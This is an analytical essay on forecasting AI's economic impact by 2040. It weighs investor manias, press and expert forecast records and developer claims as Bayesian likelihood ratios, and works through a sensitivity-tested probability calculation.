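Claims by investors, media, expert panels and AI developers don't measure how useful the technology will be. Electric lighting is the clearest case. In 1879 Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with twelve arc lamps, and a small circle of wealthy local businessmen financed his company. Cleveland had no bubble, but London investors, who could buy into the same system, put £7 million into British electrical companies in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, shares in the Anglo-American Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

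Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute much of the difference to the London Stock Exchange, which listed small companies, charged low commissions and gave buyers up to two weeks to pay. Since the technology was the same in both cities, London's bubble was not evidence about the future of electricity.

Investors have also both undervalued and overvalued successful technologies. In 1879 the National Bell Telephone Company offered shares with a face value of $100, and Goldfarb and Kirsch report that investors would pay only $50. Within months, after the telegraph company Western Union had agreed not to compete in telephones, the last of these shares sold for $600. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America fell from $568 in 1929 to $15 in 1932, a loss of 97%, although radio was a success.

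Railways and the internet both reached level 2 despite financial crashes. Relative to the British economy, the nineteenth-century railway mania was several times the size of the dot-com bubble. In February 2000 investors valued the online shop eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, which had as much revenue on a single day in 1999 as eToys had all year. By March 2001 eToys had closed. Its chief executive was wrong about the company, but much shopping did move online, and other companies made the profits.

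Morck (2021) suggests that manias might help new technologies even when investors lose money. Companies normally do too little research because it benefits society far more than the company that pays for it. A mania brings a lot of money into a new technology, which may make up part of the shortfall.

A crash can also cause delay. After the London bubble, Parliament passed a law, with the gas companies' help, that slowed the spread of electric lighting. London still lacked electric light well into the 1890s, when Paris and New York already had it. A forecaster who expects a crash in AI should therefore probably push back the date of level 2 more than they lower its probability.

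The chance of a crash depends partly on how far prices have risen. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You found 40 cases since 1928 in which the shares of a US industry more than doubled in two years and beat the market by over 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares fell by at least 40% within two years of the run-up. The chance of such a crash was 20% after a run-up that beat the market by 50 points, 53% after 100 points and 80% after 150 points.

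Even so, investors who bought after a run-up earned about the market return on average, because some industries kept rising. Health-care shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained over 65% a year for three more years. In the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. The 40 cases also overlap, since four belong to the dot-com boom, so the percentages are less certain than they look.

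Greenwood and colleagues found that sales growth did not help identify which run-ups in American stock prices would end in a crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. Growing revenue is good evidence that people use AI, but weak evidence that AI stocks will not crash. Rising volatility, new share issues and unusually large gains among younger companies were better warning signs.

AI already meets at least three of Goldfarb and Kirsch's conditions for a bubble. Nobody knows which companies will keep the profits, Anthropic's stock market listing has given investors a pure play (a company whose business is AI alone), and many people describe AI's triumph as inevitable. Goldfarb told Maryland Today, in *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, that railways, the 1920s boom, the electronics boom of the 1960s and the dot-com boom all had a narrative of inevitability.

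A crash would be weak evidence about whether AI will reach level 2. Suppose that, among widely used technologies, 60% of those that reached level 2 crashed on the way, and 70% of those that never reached it also crashed. The likelihood ratio of a crash is then 0.86, which lowers a 25% probability of reaching level 2 to 22%. Both percentages of technologies that crashed are invented. Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample cannot be used to estimate the second, because they chose technologies that researchers already considered economically important, and so included few failures.

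### Press coverage

Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, checked the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005. He found sales data for 33, mostly for 2015, and only four had sales above $10 billion. The magazine had missed at least eight other technologies above that mark, including smartphones and cloud computing.

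The magazine's hit rate was therefore at most 4 in 12, or 33%. Its record of 4 successes in 33 picks isn't enough to calculate its false-alarm rate, which also depends on how many disappointing technologies the editors could have picked but didn't. If there were 261, the 29 disappointing picks are 10% of the 290 disappointments, and a pick more than triples the odds of success. If there were only 29, the false-alarm rate is 50%, and a pick lowers the odds by a third.

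Natural language processing, one of the 29 disappointments, no longer looks like one. The field was on the 2001 list and later produced ChatGPT. Funk put its sales at between $1 billion and $5 billion, but Anthropic alone sold almost $17 billion worth of AI services in the third quarter of 2026.

News coverage tends to favour technologies that make good stories. Goldfarb and Kirsch, who read the press coverage of their 58 innovations, note that it was easier to tell a story about human flight than about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. Yet plastics went on to change many industries. AI makes a very good story, because people have been writing about artificial beings that turn on their makers since *Frankenstein*. It would probably get heavy coverage whether it was heading for level 1 or level 3, so the amount of coverage is almost no evidence of which level it will reach.

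### Expert forecasts outside AI

Experts and specialist writers have done better than the magazine in some fields. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts, made between 1991 and 2000, about the military technology of 2020. They came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a news magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

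These scores are high partly because the standard was easy to meet. A forecast counted as true if a technologically developed country had a tested prototype by 2020, if a company was selling the technology, or if someone was using it experimentally. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen close to its predicted date, and only 14% of the forecasts they assessed for 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

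Kott and Perconti had a good reason for their choice, because how widely an army uses a weapon depends on whether there is a war, which nobody expects an engineer to predict. But a prototype falls well short of level 1. They also dropped the forecasters' qualifications, such as "if research succeeds", and did not count the technologies that the forecasters had missed. Their study therefore supports the view that claims about information technology tend to be right about what engineers will be able to build, but it provides no hit rate and no evidence about impact.

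Shekelle and Goldman (2018) counted some of an expert panel's misses in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*. In 2001 the panel of researchers and clinicians estimated the likelihood of various breakthroughs in Alzheimer's disease and heart disease over the next 20 years. In 2017 a second panel judged 15 of the 17 predictions close to correct or at least "directionally correct". The first panel had not predicted three breakthroughs that happened. The share of predicted breakthroughs that happened is still unclear, because the predictions were likelihoods and some of the 15 may have been correct predictions that a breakthrough would not happen.

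### Panels on AI

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier paper in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on three benchmarks. The benchmarks tested mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts.

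The same seems to have happened again in 2026. In the spring the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups to forecast METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The median answers were:

| Group | Longest by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

By May the early version of Mythos had reached 3.1 hours, above the public's forecast for the end of the year. If the estimate of about nine hours in Naam's comparison is right for OpenAI's models, AI passed the eight-hour mark about four years before the median expert's predicted date.

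Larger surveys by the research group AI Impacts show opinion moving in the same direction. In 2023 it asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the date in the 2024 survey was earlier still, at 2042.

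If the groups who answered were comparable, these changes show that researchers came to see the earlier surveys as too cautious. None of the forecast dates has arrived, so the changes are not errors in the sense that a wrong benchmark forecast is.

The dates are less reliable because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The answer was a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the answer for every *task*. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so at least one of these answers must be badly wrong.

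A median may also fail to show that experts disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Despite the disagreement, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

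### Correcting for capability and for impact

Discounting every claim about AI by the same factor would make the errors about capability worse. Halving the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 gives 1.7 hours, which METR's results had already passed by May. If a panel has usually been too low on one kind of question, a forecaster should raise its next answer to that kind of question.

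Forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions. The group that wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, registered its forecasts in advance and compared them with what happened. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 2025 forecasters as a whole were about right on benchmarks, underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

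A forecaster who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 that turned out somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. The forecaster points out that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom, which holds that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be in the real world.

Judging by the revenue forecasts, people can also be too cautious about impact. But revenue mostly concerns level 1, and other forecasts about AI in the world have been too optimistic. Industry insiders were wrong in all 27 of their resolved predictions about self-driving cars, and OpenAI has fallen short of its own revenue plan. In 2021, Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, predicted the technology much better than its social effects. It is too early to tell whether current forecasts of level 2 or level 3 are too high or too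 low.

When a forecast combines AI's capability with its social effects, it is better to correct the two parts separately. In an invented example, an expert gives a 30% chance that AI will reach some ability by 2035 and a 50% chance that it will then change many industries by 2040, which makes a 15% chance of both. If the record on capability justifies raising the first figure to 45%, and the record on social effects justifies lowering the second to 30%, the combined chance barely changes, to 13.5%. Halving the whole forecast would have given 7.5%. How far to adjust each part is a matter of judgement.

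### What developers know and what they gain

AI developers have information that nobody else has, because they work with models months before the public sees them and know which experiments failed. The blogger Dan Luu found that this kind of detailed knowledge was common among people whose predictions about technology came true. He gave an accuracy of 50% to Steve Yegge, a programmer who drew on his experience at Amazon and Google. The famous futurists Patrick Dixon, Ray Kurzweil and Michio Kaku got 10%, 7% and 3%, respectively.

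The comparison is somewhat unfair to the futurists, because Luu took them from a list on Wikipedia but picked the better forecasters from memory. Expert forecasts did worst in Mullins's data, which is another reason not to trust expertise too much.

Luu's article is a good reason not to accept anyone's own account of their record. Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions were right, but when Luu checked the list of predictions an admirer had cited for this figure, he arrived at 7%. The gap probably reflects both strict and generous grading, but a forecaster who took the 86% at face value would trust Kurzweil far too much.

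Developers also know more about what AI will do than about how society will respond. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about history and philosophy. Some expect technology to keep accelerating, for example, while others expect it to level off. Technical knowledge does not settle this. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has described the difference between optimists and pessimists as one of disposition, and said he was "mildly depressed".

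AI developers also have reasons to make large claims, since they need investors, customers and staff. But so did the developers of nearly every heralded technology, including the ones that succeeded, so an interested party's praise normally leaves the odds of success almost unchanged. For example, if 95% of the developers of successful technologies said their technology would change the world, and 90% of the developers of disappointing ones said the same, the likelihood ratio would be 1.06, which means the claim would raise the odds of success by about 6%.

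AI developers' warnings may seem more credible than their promises, because few companies gain by calling their own product dangerous. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by Fisher and Severini, takes the more cynical view. He thinks some chief executives give such warnings because they want regulation that would protect them from new competitors. Prospect adds that people who fear AI and people who promote it both proclaim its power.

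This suspicion does not fit Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Someone who gives up a job over a belief probably holds it sincerely. But Doerr was probably sincere about the Segway too, since he backed it with $38 million. Sincerity shows that people are right only if sincere people in their position have usually been right.

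The most useful statements from developers are specific ones that would harm them if false, or that they would prefer not to make. Anthropic faces legal penalties if it misstates its revenue in a filing. OpenAI gained little from publishing that its agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Readers should give statements like these a likelihood ratio based on their content, but give "AI will change everything" a ratio close to 1 when it comes from anyone who sells AI.

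### When sources repeat one another

Suppose an investor, a newspaper, an expert and a developer all herald a technology, and each has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If they judge independently, the four ratios multiply to 81 and raise a prior of 10% to 90%. If three of them repeat the fourth, there is only one judgement, and it raises the prior to 25%.

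Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let the developer speak first, and let each of the others repeat the developer half of the time and judge independently the other half. When the technology will succeed and the developer has heralded it, each of the others heralds it with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. When it will disappoint, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The combined ratio is:

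3 × (0.95/0.65)³ = 9.4

This raises the prior to 51%. Even a moderate amount of repetition thus removes most of the force of four agreeing voices.

A source's partial dependence on the developer does not weaken its dissent. A source that only repeats the developer can never disagree, so one that does disagree must have judged independently, and its silence has the full ratio of 1/7. If the newspaper in this example stays silent while the other three sources herald the technology, the combined ratio is 3 × (0.95/0.65)² / 7, or about 0.9, so its silence roughly cancels out their support. The effect would rarely be so strong in practice, because a newspaper may also ignore a technology for lack of space.

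The sources on AI draw on one another. *Technology Review* consulted experts in each field when it chose its breakthroughs, probably including the university researchers it featured. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe how investors come to share beliefs through stories in the media. Fisher and Severini write that policymakers often defer to an overlapping group of computer scientists, technology executives and think-tank researchers. In 2023 many of these people signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. When the UN Secretary-General proposed new measures less than two weeks later, he cited the alarm of AI's own developers and presented it as the assessment of experts in general.

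Prospect makes the same complaint about the reaction to Coxon's resignation. Journalists gave his warning a lot of space but seldom asked what it was based on, apparently because they assumed people who build AI must know best. A newspaper article, a minister's speech and a rise in share prices can therefore all come from the judgement of a few people in a few companies. Sceptics who all quote one count of failed technologies are likewise relying on a single source.

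Expert panels are probably the most independent of these sources. The Forecasting Research Institute found only small differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists. The four groups may have reached similar conclusions separately, or they may all have read the same news about AI. Individual panellists disagreed widely, which suggests that they are not simply copying one another. Since economists presumably know more than programmers about how technologies affect growth, their agreement about impact is stronger evidence than the agreement of another hundred programmers.

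Panels also give probabilities, which need slightly different treatment from praise. The experts who gave a 35% chance to an impact at least as large as agriculture's did not herald it as Doerr heralded the Segway. A forecaster who wanted to turn their 35% into a likelihood ratio would need to know how often similar panels gave at least 35% to transformations that happened and to ones that did not. No such record exists for level 3.

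Without a track record, the ratio is a judgement. It should be modest because the panellists have already seen the usage figures and benchmark scores, and a forecaster who has counted those separately should credit the panel only with what its members know beyond them. A ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems reasonable for each of the steps from level 1 to level 2 and from level 2 to level 3. General enthusiasm from investors, the press and developers should not raise the ratio, because that enthusiasm is what put AI among the heralded technologies.

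## A full calculation and what it is sensitive to

This section estimates the probability that AI will have had a general-purpose impact (level 2) on the US economy by the end of 2040. The estimate requires a test of success, a prior, a likelihood ratio for each kind of evidence, and a correction for overlap. Few of these inputs come from counts of past cases, so the result is more useful for finding where people disagree than as a measurement.

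### How to judge the claim

Unless forecasters agree on a test beforehand, a believer and a sceptic could both claim in 2040 to have been right. One possible test has two parts:

- In at least half of the main industry sectors, most firms use AI to produce their goods or services, and not only for office work.
- For five years, total factor productivity (TFP, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) has grown at least 0.6 percentage points a year faster than before, and economists appointed in advance attribute most of the rise to AI.

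These thresholds are illustrative, but 0.6 points is how much TFP growth jumped in the information technology boom of the late 1990s, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The computer is a level 2 technology, so an equal jump seems a fair threshold for AI.

Economists' estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), the working paper behind that summary, reviews several. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, Filippucci and colleagues expect 0.25 to 0.6, and Aghion and Bunel expect 0.5 to 1.3. Acemoglu's figure is far below the threshold, but as Fisher and Severini point out, he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead, so his estimate ends well before 2040.

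### The calculation for level 2

The counts of past technologies and forecasts support a prior of about 40% for wide use. No one has counted how many widely used technologies go on to change many industries, so the 25% for that step is illustrative. Multiplying the two gives a prior of 10% for level 2.

The evidence about AI then changes one step or the other:

| Evidence | Step | Ratio | Range |
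|---|---|---|---|
| Usage and revenue | To wide use | 20 | 10–30 |
| Depth and breadth of use | From wide use to level 2 | 1.5 | 1–2 |
| Benchmark trends | From wide use to level 2 | 1.25 | 1–1.5 |
| Expert panels | From wide use to level 2 | 1.25 | 1–1.5 |
| No visible effect on growth | From wide use to level 2 | 0.8 | Held fixed for now |

All five ratios are illustrative. The AI figures behind them come from sources, but nobody has counted how many past successes and disappointments had similar figures.

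The calculation has three steps:

1. The prior odds of wide use are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 20 gives 13.3, a probability of 93%.
2. The prior odds of level 2 given wide use are 25 to 75, or 0.33. The four ratios for this step multiply to 1.875, which gives odds of 0.625, a probability of 38%.
3. The probability of level 2 is 0.93 × 0.385, or 36%.

The evidence raises the probability of the claim from 10% to 36%, which is equivalent to a combined likelihood ratio of 5. Using the lowest ratio in each range gives a combined ratio of about 2 and a probability of 18%, while using the highest gives a combined ratio of about 10 and a probability of 52%.

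### Results for other priors

Someone who prefers a different prior can read off the result from this table:

| Prior | Combined ratio of 3 | Combined ratio of 10 | Combined ratio of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 77% |
| 14% | 33% | 62% | 83% |
| 40% | 67% | 87% | 95% |

The 14% is Freitas-Groff's weighted mean for how often historic inventions reached level 3 within fifty years. A technology that transforms the world normally changes many industries first, so the level 2 rate for the same inventions should be at least as high. However, his method probably overstates the rate, and 2040 is only 18 years after ChatGPT's launch. The first point pushes the estimate up and the other two push it down, so 14% is a defensible, though fairly generous, prior for level 2. A prior of 5% suits someone who thinks only one in eight widely used technologies changes many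 industries by such a deadline.

Using the 40% rate for wide use as a prior for level 2 would assume that every widely used technology becomes general-purpose. A believer could also reach 40% by starting from the 80% success rate of computing forecasts and giving the next step a 50% chance. But wide use is then already so likely that the usage evidence can add little. The same ratios as before raise the 40% to 64%, and the highest ones raise it to 78%. The combined ratio is therefore about 3, and at most 5, so the believer cannot use the 87% or 95% in the bottom row.

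The column for a ratio of 30 is hard to defend with any of these priors. With a prior of 10%, a ratio of 30 would require wide use to be certain and the evidence on the second step to have a ratio of 10, but the highest ratios for that step multiply to only 3.6. The earlier evidence makes the first two columns plausible for priors of 5% to 14%, and the results in that range are between 14% and 62%.

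### Evidence with shared causes

Ignoring overlap can easily produce a combined ratio far above 30. If fast growth in users, fast growth in revenue and fast improvement on benchmarks each had an invented ratio of 5, multiplying them as if they were independent would give 125, which raises a probability of 14% to 95%. But better models attract users, and some of those users pay, so these signs often occur together.

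Counting cases shows how to correct for this. Imagine 1,000 past successes and 1,000 past disappointments:

| Signs present | Successes | Disappointments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in users | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| Fast growth in users and revenue | 400 | 40 | 10 |
| Both, and fast improvement on benchmarks | 360 | 24 | 15 |

Among technologies whose users grew fast, 80% of the successes and 40% of the disappointments also had fast revenue growth. Revenue growth therefore contributes a factor of only 2 once user growth is counted, even if its ratio is 5 on its own. Benchmarks contribute a further 1.5 after the other two are counted. Together with the factor of 5 for user growth, these multiply the odds of success by 15, which raises the probability from 14% to 71%.

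*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) models how quickly agreement loses its value when several reports come from one source that may itself be wrong. If each report has a ratio of 5 and *δ* is the correlation between one report being correct and another being correct, the model implies that two agreeing reports have:

combined ratio = (25 + 5*δ*) / (1 + 5*δ*)

The combined ratio is 25 if the two reports are uncorrelated and 5 if they are perfectly correlated. A correlation of one third lowers it to 10, so the second report multiplies the ratio by 2. In the same model, a third report multiplies it by only 1.13, less than the 1.5 in the table above. The combined ratio never exceeds about 11.5, however many reports are added, because they could all rest on the same mistaken source.

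Multiplying ratios as if they were independent sometimes does little harm. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (2013) tested this approach on medical diagnosis, and a rival method gave the preferred answer in only 5 of 24 cases. But the paper traces those failures to dependencies that the simple method ignored, which made it overcount the evidence. Data on AI companies probably overlap more than most, since one new model can raise test scores, user numbers and revenue within a few months.

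The 36% for level 2 already includes this correction. Users and revenue share one ratio, and the 1.25 for benchmarks covers only the evidence that benchmarks add once the forecaster knows about usage.

### The calculation for level 3

One possible test for level 3 is whether AI raises growth in output per person in the leading economies to at least 10% a year by 2040. A deep change in society without such growth could also count, but it would be much harder to judge.

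None of the six general-purpose technologies made the step from level 2 to level 3, so the small-sample estimator gives it a 7% probability. That figure has no deadline, so a lower prior of 5% is reasonable, though illustrative, for 2040. Faster AI research gets a ratio of 1.5, the lower end of its range, because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. Expert panels again get 1.25. Together, the two ratios multiply to 1.875 and raise the probability of this step from 5% to 9%.

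Multiplying 9% by the 36% for level 2 gives 3.2% for level 3. The prior for all three steps together was 0.5%. The lowest ratios give 1.3% and the highest 7.1%.

More users would hardly change this result. Evidence from usage and revenue has already raised level 3 from 1.1% to 3.2%. If wide use became certain, level 3 would rise only to 3.5%.

The prior matters much more. If we judge that the steam engine reached level 3 on its own, the estimator gives 21% for the last step instead of 7%. Using 21% in place of the 5% nearly quadruples the forecast, to 12%.

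The other large influence is whether AI can speed up its own development. Suppose again that level 3 follows level 2 half of the time if AI does every essential step of its own development, and use the 5% prior if it does not. A 20% chance of the first possibility then gives 14% for the last step and 5% for level 3 overall, and a 60% chance gives 32% and 11%. (In this version the forecaster should drop the separate ratio for faster AI research, since that evidence is already a reason for choosing 20% or 60%.)

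The assumption that level 3 would follow half the time is in dispute. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100, sixty years later than 2040, if AI can broadly replace human labour.

The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect much less. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their combined forecasts give only a 10% chance that growth in 2050 would exceed 8.4%.

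Replacing the half with a tenth gives level 3 a probability of 2.1% if AI has a 20% chance of doing all its own development, and 2.9% if it has a 60% chance. Someone who expects AI to improve itself should therefore have a high forecast only if they also expect the economy to respond.

### Where sceptics and believers differ most

People who agree on the evidence can still give it very different strengths. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) gives the example of a researcher with twelve observations about why a democracy broke down, nine favouring one explanation and three favouring its rival. The researcher gives each ordinary observation a likelihood ratio of 5 and one incriminating memo a ratio of 50, for a combined ratio of 156,250. A colleague who uses 1.5 and 2 gets 15.2 from the same observations.

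López and colleagues recommend stating every assumption so that a researcher can change one at a time and see whether the conclusion changes. The table does this for AI, starting from 36% for level 2 and 3.2% for level 3 and replacing each input in turn with a sceptic's value and then a believer's. The ranges are illustrative, except for the priors of 33% and 80% for wide use and 21% for the last step, which come from the records of past cases.

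| Input | Sceptic and believer | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior for wide use | 33%, 80% | 35–38% | 3.1–3.4% |
| Ratio for usage and revenue | 10, 30 | 33–37% | 3.0–3.3% |
| Prior for level 2 given wide use | 10%, 50% | 16–61% | 1.4–5.4% |
| Ratio for depth and breadth of use | 1, 2 | 27–42% | 2.5–3.8% |
| Ratio for benchmark trends | 1, 1.5 | 31–40% | 2.8–3.6% |
| Ratio for missing growth | 0.5, 1 | 26–41% | 2.3–3.7% |
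| Ratio for expert panels, at both steps | 1, 1.5 | 31–40% | 2.3–4.2% |
| Prior for level 3 given level 2 | 2%, 21% | 36% | 1.3–12% |
| Ratio for faster AI research | 1, 2 | 36% | 2.2–4.2% |

The largest disagreements are over how often a widely used technology changes many industries, for level 2, and how often a general-purpose technology transforms society, for level 3. The number of users and the latest test score affect the result far less, although much of the public debate is about them.

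Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among economists. Disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounted for 0.3% of the variation in forecasts of US growth in 2030, while disagreement about what a given amount of progress would do to the economy accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about AI itself. The survey is better evidence because it measures both kinds of disagreement, though its result depends on respondents having understood the scenarios in much the same way.

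People who otherwise agree can also disagree because of the deadline. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that someone can expect very capable AI soon and still expect it to spread slowly. The economic sceptics it describes predict a transformation in the 2040s or later, so many of them would reject the claim for 2040 but accept it for 2060. If moving the deadline to 2060 raised the prior for level 2 given wide use from 25% to 40%, the result would rise from 36% to 52%.

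Changing one input at a time understates how far apart the two camps are, because someone who is sceptical about one input is usually sceptical about others. Using all the sceptical values in the table gives 4% for level 2 and 0.1% for level 3, while using all the believers' values gives 81% and 36%.

The AI experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as large as electricity's and a 35% chance that it will be at least as large as agriculture's, which puts them close to the believer's end. The superforecasters' figures add up to about 66% and 32%. To reach 70% for level 2 with the ratios used here, a forecaster would have to think that about 62% of widely used technologies change many industries in time, instead of 25%.

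The economists' median forecasts are less favourable to the claim, with labour productivity growth rising from 1.94% in 2025 to 2.5% in 2050. That rise of about 0.56 points would just miss the threshold of 0.6 and come ten years late. Labour productivity is only a rough substitute for TFP, because it also rises when firms buy more equipment. Neither panel is a reliable check, since forecasts about the economy were the least accurate kind in Mullins's data. Averaging the 36% with the experts' 70% would also count the experts' opinion twice, because the panel ratio of 1.25 already includes it.

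### Keeping the estimate current

Before new data arrive, a forecaster should write down which observations would change each ratio, and by how much. Otherwise it is tempting to treat good news as strong evidence and explain bad news away. The following list is for the end of 2030, with invented shares:

| Observation | Ratio it would replace | Share of successes and disappointments that would show it | New ratio if seen | New ratio if not |
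|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI assists at least 18% of US work hours | Depth and breadth of use (1.5) | 60%, 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| US labour productivity grows at least 2.5% a year | Missing growth (0.8) | 40%, 10% | 4 | 0.67 |
| Agents succeed at 80% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours | Benchmark trends (1.25) | 80%, 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| AI progress doubles its pace again without a matching rise in spending | Faster AI research (1.5) | 50%, 10% | 5 | 0.56 |

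In the first three rows, a success is a widely used technology that reaches level 2, while in the last row it is a general-purpose technology that reaches level 3. The last two columns are calculated from the shares. For example, the first sign has a ratio of 60/20 if it is seen and 40/80 if it is not. Anyone who would raise the forecast after seeing a sign must lower it if the sign is not seen.

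Observations that experts disagree about are especially useful. The median expert consulted by Murphy and colleagues expects AI to assist 18% of US work hours by 2030. The economists' median forecast is 10.1% overall, 8% if AI progresses slowly, and 24.2% if it progresses rapidly. In this calculation, the probability of level 2 would rise from 36% to 52% if the share reaches 18% by 2030, and fall to 16% if it doesn't.

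A new reading of the same measure should replace the old one:

new odds = old odds × (new ratio / old ratio)

The odds here are for the step that the evidence bears on. When METR's 80% time horizon roughly doubled in May 2026, the new result already included the progress shown by the earlier one. If the earlier result justified a ratio of 1.2 and the new one justifies 1.3, the calculation should use only 1.3. Multiplying the two would give 1.56 and count the earlier progress twice.

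The same rule applies to unfavorable evidence. Replacing the present ratio of 0.8 for missing growth with the illustrative year-ten ratio of 0.31 would lower level 2 from 36% to 18%. Multiplying by both ratios would be a mistake, and would lower it to 15%.

When a measure changes, as it did when the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI use, it is better to reset the ratio using only the new series.

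The priors describe other technologies, so only better records of the past should change them, not news about AI. The most valuable record would be a count of how many widely used technologies went on to change many industries, and how long they took. It would replace the illustrative 25%, which affects the level 2 result more than any other input.
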